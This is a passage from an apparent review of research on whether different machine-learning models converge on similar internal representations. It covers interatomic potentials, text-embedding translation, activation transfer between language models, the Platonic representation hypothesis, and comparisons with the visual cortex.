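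The researchers don't find this surprising, because many different embeddings can support accurate predictions. In principle, a model could store the energy as the first number in its embedding and fill the rest with unrelated details of the structure. Two such models could predict energies equally well, but neither embedding would predict much of the other. The errors are therefore evidence against the idea that MLIPs hold one representation in different coordinates, but they don't show that the models differ on anything that affects the energy.

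The result also depends on which layer the embeddings come from. Chorna and colleagues took their main embeddings from the end of the readout layers. When they used embeddings from just before the readout instead, the average errors fell to 0.54 and 0.30. The MIT researchers also took their embeddings from before the readout, where these results suggest models are more alike.

Li and Walsh's high scores and Chorna and colleagues' large errors are closer than they look. If two sets of embeddings have the same overall spread, a rotation score of *c* leaves 1 − *c*² of the variation unexplained. On the other group's scale, this is

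error = √(1 − *c*²)

A score of 0.86 therefore corresponds to an error of about 0.51. The conversion is approximate because Li and Walsh scored the anchor descriptions rather than the original embeddings. Even so, a high similarity score can leave a quarter of the variation unexplained.

The MIT and Imperial studies compared different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about Orb V3. The MIT researchers compared averages over whole small molecules and found that conservative Orb models aligned strongly with MACE. In the Imperial study, Li and Walsh compared individual atoms in crystals and found almost no neighbours in common. Averages over molecules can agree even when the atoms' embeddings differ.

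To test what averaging leaves out, Chorna and colleagues described each structure by eight statistics of its atoms' embeddings, including the average, the variance and a measure of skewness. Between models, the global error rose to 0.87 and the local error to 0.83. Maps of the structures looked loosely alike across models when drawn from the averages alone, but the resemblance almost disappeared with all eight statistics.

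However, that test exaggerates the differences. The variance along a rotated axis depends on how the original coordinates vary together, which these statistics don't include. Two copies of one model that differed only by a rotation could therefore do badly on the test. The atom-by-atom errors are better evidence, because a linear map can undo any rotation.

The three studies are compatible if MLIPs arrange matter in broadly the same way, based largely on elements and their surroundings, but represent finer structural detail differently. To test whether one model can use another's representations in practice, researchers could fit a map from UMA's embeddings to MACE's, pass the mapped embeddings through MACE's readout, and compare the resulting energies with MACE's own. None of the three studies reports this simple experiment. If the energies matched, researchers could then test forces, which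 depend on how the energy changes as each atom moves and would reveal errors that comparing energies might miss.

### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Fitting a map between two models' embeddings usually requires pairs of embeddings, one from each model for the same input. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted maps without any pairs. They worked with text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into one list of numbers so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. The MIT researchers cite this kind of translation as one reason to look for a common representation in science.

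They gave two models different texts, a million for each, and trained a translator called vec2vec on the two unmatched sets of embeddings. One small network converts each model's embeddings into a common space, and another converts them out of it. Training combines several goals:

- Other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make this harder.
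- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
- Inner products between pairs of embeddings should stay the same after translation.

The first goal ensures only that the translated embeddings look right as a group. A translator could meet this goal while giving every text the embedding of some other text. The other two goals help prevent this. When Jha and colleagues removed either one in a test on one pair of models, the share of texts correctly matched fell from 91% to about zero.

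They tested translations between five models, in both directions, by checking whether each translated embedding was closest to the correct text among 8,192. Across the 20 combinations of source and target model, 82% to 100% of translated embeddings were. Six combinations didn't need translation, because three of the models were built on the same network, BERT, and their original embeddings already matched almost perfectly. In the other 14, matching without translation was no better than chance.

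The researchers had trained the translators on questions and answers from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell on unfamiliar text. On medical records, translations between models built on different networks found the correct record between 1% and 60% of the time. Accuracy for translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, ranged from nearly 0% to 72%.

This creates a privacy risk, because someone who stole a database of embeddings could learn about the original texts without access to the model that made them. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered information from as many as 80% of a sample of 50 emails.

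A much simpler map does as well or better. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, groups each model's embeddings into clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them. The paired clusters serve as anchors, like the atoms in Li and Walsh's method, and provide rough matches between individual texts. Dar fits a rotation to these matches and improves it over many rounds, allowing slight departures from a pure rotation. With 60,000 texts, the method found the right match 96% to 100% of the time for the same 20 translations. It ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor.

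This is good evidence that the five text models have nearly the same geometry on familiar text. But a translated embedding passes the test if it is closer to the right text's embedding than to 8,191 others, so it doesn't have to match exactly. A network that computes with the translated embedding may need a closer match.

### Moving "France" between language models

In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford write that "similar does not mean *interchangeable*". They tested whether one language model can use another's representations by inserting them while it was answering a question.

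A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Suppose one model, the recipient, answers "Berlin" when given the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Cheng and colleagues take another model's hidden state at the word "France", rotate and rescale it, and replace the recipient's hidden state at "Germany" with the result. The rest of the recipient runs as usual. The transfer has worked if the recipient's answer changes to "Paris".

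According to earlier research on how language models recall facts, later layers use the hidden state at the end of a country's name to look up its capital. The experiment replaces only that hidden state, so the recipient model retrieves "Paris" using its own weights rather than getting the answer from the donor model.

The map from a donor state *z*(A) to a recipient state *z*(B) is

*z*(B) = μ(B) + *s* × *R* × (*z*(A) − μ(A))

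where μ(A) and μ(B) are the two models' average states, *R* is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and *s* is a single number that adjusts the overall spread. In an invented two-number example, the donor's average is (1, 1) and its state for France is (4, 5). Subtracting the average gives (3, 4), a quarter-turn gives (−4, 3), and doubling gives (−8, 6). If the recipient's average is (10, 0), the state that goes into the recipient is (2, 6).

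To find *R*, the researchers used fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. They chose the rotation that brought the donor's states as close as possible to the recipient's, which takes one standard matrix calculation and no gradual training. They then tested the map on subjects they hadn't used to fit it. This matters because even a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters (4,096 × 4,095 / 2) for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

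Across 20 pairings of 12 models, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases (range 34% to 46%). Random and mismatched rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. The best baseline is the recipient's own state for "France", which needs no translation and produced "Paris" in a median of 55% of cases. Its failures come from the swap itself, probably in part because the recipient's other hidden states still contain information about Germany. Against this baseline, the rotated state worked about three-quarters as well.

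More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can stretch axes as well as rotate them, did significantly better than the rotation in one of the 20 pairings and worse in 11. A small trained network also did better in one and worse in 11. Rotating representations from one model to a second and then to a third kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of a direct rotation.

Cheng and colleagues identified facts that a model had stored but failed to produce. When they transferred a rotated state from another model into it, the model recalled 18% of those facts.

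These results are much stronger evidence of interchangeability than a similarity score, but they concern one kind of task. The main test used only facts that both models already knew, in 16 relations such as capitals and authors. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to transfer an intermediate step of reasoning instead, using a linear map from a language model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The map fitted closely, but the transferred states didn't help the larger model answer questions that required several steps. The models were far smaller than those at Stanford, which could explain part of the difference.

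### When an interpretability tool carries over

Interpretability researchers study what a network's internal numbers represent and how the network uses them, often with probes and steering vectors. A probe is a small model that predicts a property from an embedding, such as whether a material conducts electricity. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. Both depend on the coordinates of the model they were made for, so neither will normally work in another model without a map between the two models' coordinates.

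Representations transfer most easily between a model and its fine-tuned versions. Chorna and colleagues fine-tuned a PET model on a battery material in four ways and could convert each version's embeddings to the original's and back almost perfectly. A probe built for the original should therefore need little adjustment to work on the fine-tuned versions, at least for that material.

A probe may transfer between separately trained models in only one direction. MACE-MP's embeddings predict MACE-OFF's much better than the reverse, so a probe built for MACE-OFF could work on embeddings mapped from MACE-MP. But a probe built for MACE-MP might depend on information that can't be recovered from MACE-OFF's embeddings.

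A map's average error is not enough to predict whether a particular probe will work. If a map recovers 56% of the variation in an embedding, a probe will work perfectly if it uses only the recovered part and fail if it uses only the rest. Li and Walsh's results suggest that a probe for the elements in a material is more likely to transfer than one that distinguishes two crystal forms of the same compound.

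*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that process text from left to right with models that use the words on both sides. It reports that this difference in architecture predicted similarity in the middle layers, as measured by CKA, better than which company built the model or where its training data came from. The results for neighbour overlap were inconclusive.

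Transfer can still work between very different models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers fitted a rotation using words, then applied it to vectors they had left out of the fit. The rotated vectors steered vision models, including image classifiers trained without text. Steering is a more demanding test than measuring the similarity between images and captions, because the vectors have to change what the receiving model does.

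Before relying on a transferred tool, researchers would need to test it on inputs not used to fit the map, including the kinds of input they care about. A translation can get worse quickly on unfamiliar material, as it did with the medical records. Researchers would also need to compare the tool's results with those from a random map and from a tool built for the receiving model, as Cheng and colleagues did. For a steering vector, they should check for unwanted changes in behaviour as well as the intended one.

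A finding about one model can hold for another even if the tool used to make it doesn't transfer. If researchers discover that one MLIP groups elements by their column in the periodic table, they can look for the same grouping in another model without mapping between the two models' representations. Li and Walsh similarly used their anchor descriptions to diagnose faults. When they fine-tuned a MACE model on copper alone, its embeddings of gold atoms collapsed towards a single point, and the model wrongly predicted that two gold atoms repel each other. Another form of fine-tuning kept the gold embeddings in place and avoided the error. Researchers could look for the same collapse in other models, but they would still have to check whether it predicts the same error there.

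### Distillation and cheaper models

One of the MIT researchers' several practical proposals is to distil large models into small ones, because their similarity scores show that small and large models from the same family have similar representations. Chorna and colleagues' results support this for some families, such as MACE-MP, whose three sizes have embeddings that can be predicted from one another almost perfectly. But predicting the large MACE-OFF model's embeddings from those of its smaller versions left about 23% of the variation unexplained (an error of 0.48), so a small model can lack part of what a larger one represents.

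The MIT researchers also suggest using alignment scores to help train generative models, which produce new molecular structures. They cite a model of molecular shapes that trained much faster when its developers encouraged its representations to match those of an existing MLIP. Developers would use the scores to choose which MLIP to match. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't train a generative model themselves or test whether a better-aligned MLIP would speed up training more.

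The MIT researchers also recommend looking for models that need less computation but whose representations are close to those of large, accurate ones. Their example is conservative Orb V3, because its representations are similar to those of models with built-in symmetry. Choosing a model this way can miss errors in how it handles rotation. When Li and Walsh rotated a crystal of barium cerate, the Orb models' embeddings changed, although the material was the same. The models also made qualitatively wrong predictions about how the crystal vibrates. The MIT researchers themselves write that built-in symmetry is essential for simulating the motion of atoms.

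An alignment score could still help a chemist shortlist models that take little computation to run, particularly when there are few reference calculations for the material. The final choice should depend on how well each model performs the intended task. For a simulation, testing this includes checking forces, vibrations and whether energy stays constant.

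## Why models might come to represent the world alike

The reason models agree affects what to expect of future models, though it matters little to someone choosing an MLIP today. If today's models agree because their developers used the same few datasets, new data could end the agreement. But better models should agree more if the agreement comes from having all learned something about matter. The MIT researchers take this second view, suggesting that foundation models "learn a common underlying representation of physical reality".

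The MIT study's reasoning follows the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed for vision and language models in 2024. The hypothesis combines the "Anna Karenina" idea, that all successful models represent data alike, with the claim that they share a statistical model of the reality behind the data, covering which events occur and how often they occur together. AI models could represent data alike without sharing this model of reality, for example if they had all learned the same mistake. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Training data correspond to the shadows.

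### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the idea that different kinds of data record the same events. When a dog runs along a beach, a camera may capture the scene in pixels and a writer may describe it in a sentence. A model that learns the patterns in either images or text should learn something about dogs and beaches.

One objection is that some information appears in only one kind of data. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They reply that agreement between models should still rise as far as the shared information allows, and that what is left out may not matter much in practice. CLIP, whose training keeps only what images and captions have in common, does well on many image-only tasks. For models of matter, the objection matters little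 for small molecules at rest but applies fully to distorted ones.

The next premise is that more tasks leave fewer workable representations. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, fur or many other features, but fewer representations will work if it also has to judge distances and recognise materials. Each training example adds a constraint too, so more data should have the same effect. Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on varied visual tasks and found that the models that solved more of them had more similar representations. This is better evidence of convergence than the MIT plots, which compare every model with a single top-performing model.

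Specialised models may not converge. A model that predicts protein structures has little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and either may work best with a shortcut unrelated to the rest of reality. Huh and colleagues concede this and limit their argument to models that perform many tasks. Strictly, that excludes MLIPs, which predict little besides energies and forces. But an MLIP has to predict them for millions of structures containing most of the elements, and each structure constrains the representations it can learn.

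Model size matters here because a small network may be unable to compute the best representation. Two small networks might then end up with different approximations, while two large ones could both reach the best. This argument assumes that one best representation exists and that different training objectives lead to it. Huh and colleagues only suppose that such a representation exists, and they expect convergence only between objectives with similar solutions. Materials models don't always have such objectives. Chorna and colleagues' two PET models were about as different as unrelated MLIPs because they had learned different properties.

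Extra capacity could also make models less alike, since a large network can fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues therefore add the premise that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and that larger ones do so more strongly. The simplest fit may not be the true one, so networks can arrive at the same wrong fit, as with the MLIPs that all made bonds too soft.

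A rival explanation is that models are alike because their developers make similar choices. Researchers reuse one another's datasets and designs, often aim for humanlike performance, and favour methods that run well on the available chips. Huh and colleagues list this as a limitation and don't rebut it. String models and MLIPs differ in their data, their designs and what they learn to predict, so their developers had little to copy from one another. The MIT researchers still found some agreement between them, which is the best evidence against this explanation. Copying is a more convincing explanation for the agreement among the 30 MLIPs that share materials datasets.

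### Learning which events occur together

Huh and colleagues prove a version of their claim for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each kind of data records every event in its own fixed way, so one can always work out the event from the record. This one-to-one correspondence is called a bijection.

The proof concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations from nearby moments from pairs picked at random. With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough, the inner product of two embeddings comes to equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations, plus a constant:

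PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) )

*P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together, and *P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose dogs, leads and buses each make up a quarter of all events. Any two of them would then occur together with probability 0.0625 if they were unrelated. If the actual probability is 0.10 for dogs and leads, their PMI is ln(0.10/0.0625), or about 0.47. If it is 0.03 for dogs and buses, their PMI is ln(0.03/0.0625), or about −0.73.

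If every dog produces the same image and the same word, then images and words occur together exactly as often as the events do. An image model *f* and a text model *g* therefore learn the same table:

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) − *c* = PMI(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) · *g*(*b*) − *c*′

Centering removes the constants *c* and *c*′, so linear CKA between the two models would be 1.

The result fails when one kind of data loses information. Suppose dogs occur with leads 1.6 times as often as chance predicts, cats occur with leads 0.4 times as often, and the two animals are equally common. If a writer calls both animals "pet", that word occurs with leads exactly as often as chance predicts, so its PMI with leads is 0. The image model still has separate PMI values of 0.47 for dogs and −0.92 for cats.

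*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) traces the shared PMI table to this assumption that nothing is lost, and calls the Platonic hypothesis unmotivated. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly requires the assumption, but give an example where real data come close to meeting it. They estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and separately from language models. Both sets of similarities roughly matched human colour perception.

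The proof also implies that models should share their whole geometry, which is more than researchers have found. When Gröger and colleagues reran the image-text experiment, the results supported a trend towards similarity mainly in which items each model places close together.

### When training uses two views of one scene

Contrastive learners of this kind are an idealisation. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of methods already in use. A JEPA learns to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing. A further rule prevents it from giving everything the same embedding. In the version with the most complete proof, training minimises

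average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖² over all pairs of views (*x*, *x*′)

while every coordinate of *f* keeps a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.

The theorem applies to models trained separately on different kinds of data. If each kind of data identifies the underlying object, and training pairs up the same objects in each, the models are solving the same problem. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations and reflections, the models' solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, compares such representations to one sculpture seen from different angles.

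Suppose training pairs each of the four molecules from the earlier examples with itself half the time, with the other molecule of its type 40% of the time, and with each of the remaining two 5% of the time. With one number per molecule, the best embedding is +1 for both alcohols and −1 for both ring-shaped molecules, or the reverse. A string model and a coordinate model would both find it without receiving each other's data.

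The guarantee fails with two numbers per molecule. The second number can separate either methanol from ethanol or benzene from toluene equally well, so two optimal models could differ. In general, the theorem requires the last eigenvalue the embedding uses to be larger than the next. Apart from a trivial value of 1, the eigenvalues of the table of pairings here are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the condition holds with one number per molecule but not with two.

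Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the two models' pairings differ, the models' disagreement is at most proportional to the difference between the pairings, divided by the gap. In 300 small invented worlds, the disagreement never exceeded 18% of this limit.

The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal. Balestriero and LeCun call two people's captions of one photograph good views, because the captions share only the scene. Two copies of one caption with different words hidden are bad views, because they also share the writer's wording. A network trained on bad views uses part of its embedding to represent the wording, and no image model can match that part. When the researchers trained text models on captions from the website Flickr, the scene accounted for about 80% of the leading part of the embedding with good views, compared with 66% with bad views.

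Next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model, pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. Balestriero and LeCun show that its training objective has the same form as a JEPA's, with two parts of one document as the views. These are bad views because both parts share an author and a style. Their theorems don't strictly cover next-token prediction, so part of their argument is informal, and they tested whether models trained this way align slowly with vision models, as they expected.

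Researchers trained text models with 109 million parameters on descriptions of web images and compared them with DINOv2, a vision model. A text model trained with good views shared 10.9% of its neighbours with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. One trained with next-token prediction reached 11.1% after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many. The chance level is about 1%.

The factor of 42 needs qualification. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the factor is 14 when counted in texts rather than samples. The researchers also scored the next-token model only at the end of its training, so it may have reached that level sooner. More importantly, an image-captioning model wrote two of the three descriptions of each image, so those two carry information from a system trained on images and text together. In a smaller test that used only the original web text and a paraphrase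 of it, the share of common neighbours fell from 10.7% to 6.0%. Both methods received the same texts in the main comparison, so the advantage of good views there is real, but it depends on knowing which texts describe the same image.

The best text model in these experiments shared 18.4% of its neighbours with DINOv2, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger, shared 15.4%. Both figures are far from the complete agreement in the theorem. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that no experiment met the theorem's conditions exactly. DINOv2 and most of their image models learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views.

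One of their video tests complicates the Platonic interpretation. They trained one image model on crops of single frames and another on different frames of the same clip, which are good views. DINOv2 shared more neighbours with the model trained on crops (14.4%, against 13.2% with the other). So two models can form similar representations because their training treated the same inputs as equivalent, whether or not that reflects how the world is organised.

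### When two networks solve the same hard task

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) derive the similarity between networks from the difficulty of the task they solve. They start from the idea that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two networks that solve a hard task are more likely to be alike. Huh and colleagues used the same idea informally in their premise about tasks.

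In the theory, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant shift, converts one layer's numbers into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment in two successive layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one, if the task makes the network use all of that earlier layer's units.

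The reason is the non-linear step between layers, which in many networks keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose two units in one network hold the values *z*₁ and *z*₂, and two units in another hold their sum and difference. A linear map converts one pair into the other. After the non-linear step, the first network's outputs bend where *z*₁ or *z*₂ is 0, but the second network's outputs bend where the sum or difference is 0. A linear map can't move these bends, so the two networks could not also be weakly aligned at the next layer.

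To measure difficulty, Yamins and Nayebi count the smallest number of units, *m*, that a layer must use to solve the task to a given accuracy. If the layer has *d* units,

share of units that match ≥ *m*/*d*

In a layer of 100 units where the task requires at least 80, at least 80% would match.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if the last layers of two networks are weakly aligned, the earlier layers align as well, one after another, working backwards. This result requires the networks to be minimal, meaning that no unit duplicates the work of others. There are exceptions, but they have probability zero if the networks' weights are picked at random. Training doesn't pick weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favour the exceptions.

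The theory matters for similarity scores because extra copies of a unit change the distances between inputs without adding information. Suppose one model has two independent units of equal spread, and another has one copy of the first and nine of the second. Linear CKA between them is only 10/√(2 × 82), or about 0.78, although they contain the same information. Some of the differences between real models may also come from extra copies rather than different information.

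Contravariance theory predicts that two solutions to the same task should agree closely. The Platonic hypothesis makes a different prediction, about solutions to different tasks in the same world, where Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement.

### How well the theories fit models of matter

None of these proofs applies to the models in the MIT study as they stand. The table shows how far the models meet the main assumptions.

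| Assumption | A string model and an MLIP | Two MLIPs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs carry the same information | Nearly, for small molecules at rest | Yes |
| Training on pairs of related observations | No | No |
| Same task | No | Mostly |
| No redundant units | Unknown | Unknown |

MLIPs learn by fitting energies and forces. MolFormer learned by filling in hidden parts of strings and ChemGPT by predicting what comes next, so in Balestriero and LeCun's terms both had bad views. Chemists could supply better ones, such as the strings `C=O` and `O=C`, which both represent formaldehyde, or two rotated sets of its atomic coordinates. But if training only paired each molecule with itself, every arrangement of the representations that kept their dimensions uncorrelated would be equally good, so the theorem would not single one out. Training would also need pairs of different molecules, such as those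 that turn into each other in a reaction.

Pairs of MLIPs come closest to meeting the conditions of contravariance theory, since they perform nearly the same task on the same inputs. Yet linear maps between the four MLIPs that Chorna and colleagues compared left about 44% of the variation unexplained. This may be because the models have redundant units, or because their training data differ enough to amount to different tasks. To judge whether a model has redundant units, Yamins and Nayebi argue that one should compare the number of units a task requires with the width of a layer, not with the total number of parameters.

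### Physical reality or a common source of labels

An MLIP learns mostly from the output of DFT programs, though the MIT researchers write of physical reality. For all but four of the MLIP entries, the DFT output consists of PBE energies. According to the list of models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, the three MACE-OFF entries learned from a more elaborate type of functional, called a hybrid, and PET-MAD learned from PBEsol, a variant of PBE.

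*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that models converge on the statistics of whatever process generates their data, from a strong one, that they recover the structure of reality itself. The paper argues that the hypothesis can't support the strong reading because it lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. MLIPs are a clear example of the problem. Their training energies come from a calculation, so their embeddings could be described as representing either materials or PBE, the approximation used in that calculation.

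The two descriptions differ only where PBE is wrong. Suppose two forms of a crystal differ in energy by 0.02 eV per atom and PBE puts the wrong one lower. If 30 models all reproduce that error, their agreement comes from their labels. If the forms differ by 1 eV and PBE is off by only 0.02 eV, models that match PBE also rank the real forms correctly. DFT is accurate enough for many purposes, so much of what MLIPs learn from it must also be true of matter. Shared labels are more of a concern for the fine distinctions that nearest-neighbour scores measure.

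Comparing models trained with different versions of DFT is one way to estimate the effect of labels. MACE-OFF aligned weakly with most of the PBE models, as expected if labels mattered, but it was also trained on different structures. PET-MAD differs from the others in design and data too. The cleanest comparison is between Chorna and colleagues' two MatPES models, which differ only in the version of DFT. One model's embeddings predicted roughly 90% of the variation in the other's, so most of the representation stayed the same when the labels changed. But all versions of DFT approximate the same theory and share many of its simplifications, so this comparison doesn't rule out errors common to all of them.

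The string models provide a stronger test, because they had no DFT labels and still agreed with MLIPs on QM9. But this agreement doesn't show that both kinds of model learned about molecules directly from nature, because the molecular shapes in QM9 came from DFT calculations, and a SMILES string already contains chemists' conclusions about which atoms are bonded and how.

Protein models learned from natural sequences and experimentally determined structures, so labels from density functional theory can't explain their strong agreement across these kinds of data. The agreement may instead arise because the structure models were also trained on sequences.

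Li and Walsh's study of seven MLIPs gives a better reason to connect shared representations with reality. In Imperial's announcement, Kakar reports that every model organised the elements in the same periodic pattern, and Walsh describes the work as a step towards Plato's "ideal" reality. Chemists had grouped the halogens together from experiments long before anyone could calculate with DFT, so that grouping is a fact about the elements rather than an artefact of PBE. The case for a shared picture of reality is strongest for broad chemical patterns, because the models agreed much less on finer structural detail.

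Sharing a source of labels probably makes MLIPs agree more, but it can't be the only cause of agreement between models of matter. To separate its effect from that of other causes, researchers could look at materials for which PBE and laboratory measurements disagree, and check whether models trained without DFT labels arrange these materials as PBE-trained models do.

### Vision models and the brain

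Models can be compared with brains, which engineers didn't build. Huh and colleagues suggest that vision models and brains may be alike because both have to extract the structure of the same scenes. Yamins and Nayebi cite a long series of studies in which networks that performed better at a task also predicted brain activity better. They conclude that such convergence is probably inevitable among minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

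In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) agrees that convergence is the default but collects evidence that it has stalled. Vision models account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and this share has hardly changed in ten years. Mineault cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which models that classified images with more than about 70% accuracy predicted these neurons' responses less well than weaker models did. Gokce and Schrimpf found that with more training data, models' behaviour kept becoming more humanlike while their match with neurons levelled off. The MIT researchers report no such reversal among MLIPs, but these results show that a trend in weaker models does not always continue in stronger ones.

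Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict the units of vision models from recorded neurons than to predict the neurons from the models. Mineault infers that the models represent more features than the brain, possibly including fragile ones that don't help with new images. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were easier to predict from neurons, which supports this interpretation.

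Chen and Bonner, however, found a small number of dimensions common to brains and many different networks. Mineault reconciles the two findings by pointing out that Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to the dimensions along which responses vary most. Models could share a few of these and still have many weaker dimensions of their own. Linear CKA is weighted in the same way, so two models of matter could have a high CKA score and still differ in their weaker dimensions.

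The extra dimensions also matter for contravariance theory. If they contribute nothing to the task, the models aren't minimal, so the proof that agreement spreads backwards through the layers doesn't apply to them. If they do contribute, the brain may be solving a different task from the one researchers set the models, or the same task under tighter constraints. In either case, present-day vision models can differ from the brain even if the theory is correct.

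Models that process several senses at once may come closer to representing the world as brains do. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that handle video, sound and text together and propose that such models converge on brain-like representations. Their predictions of brain activity, based on the models' hidden states, ranked first in a public competition's test on unfamiliar material. This ranking doesn't show that models become more brain-like as they improve. Zhang and colleagues also traced the match to a small subset of the models' features, and removing those features made the predictions worse. That fits Mineault's account, in which brains and models share a small core and differ in much of the rest.
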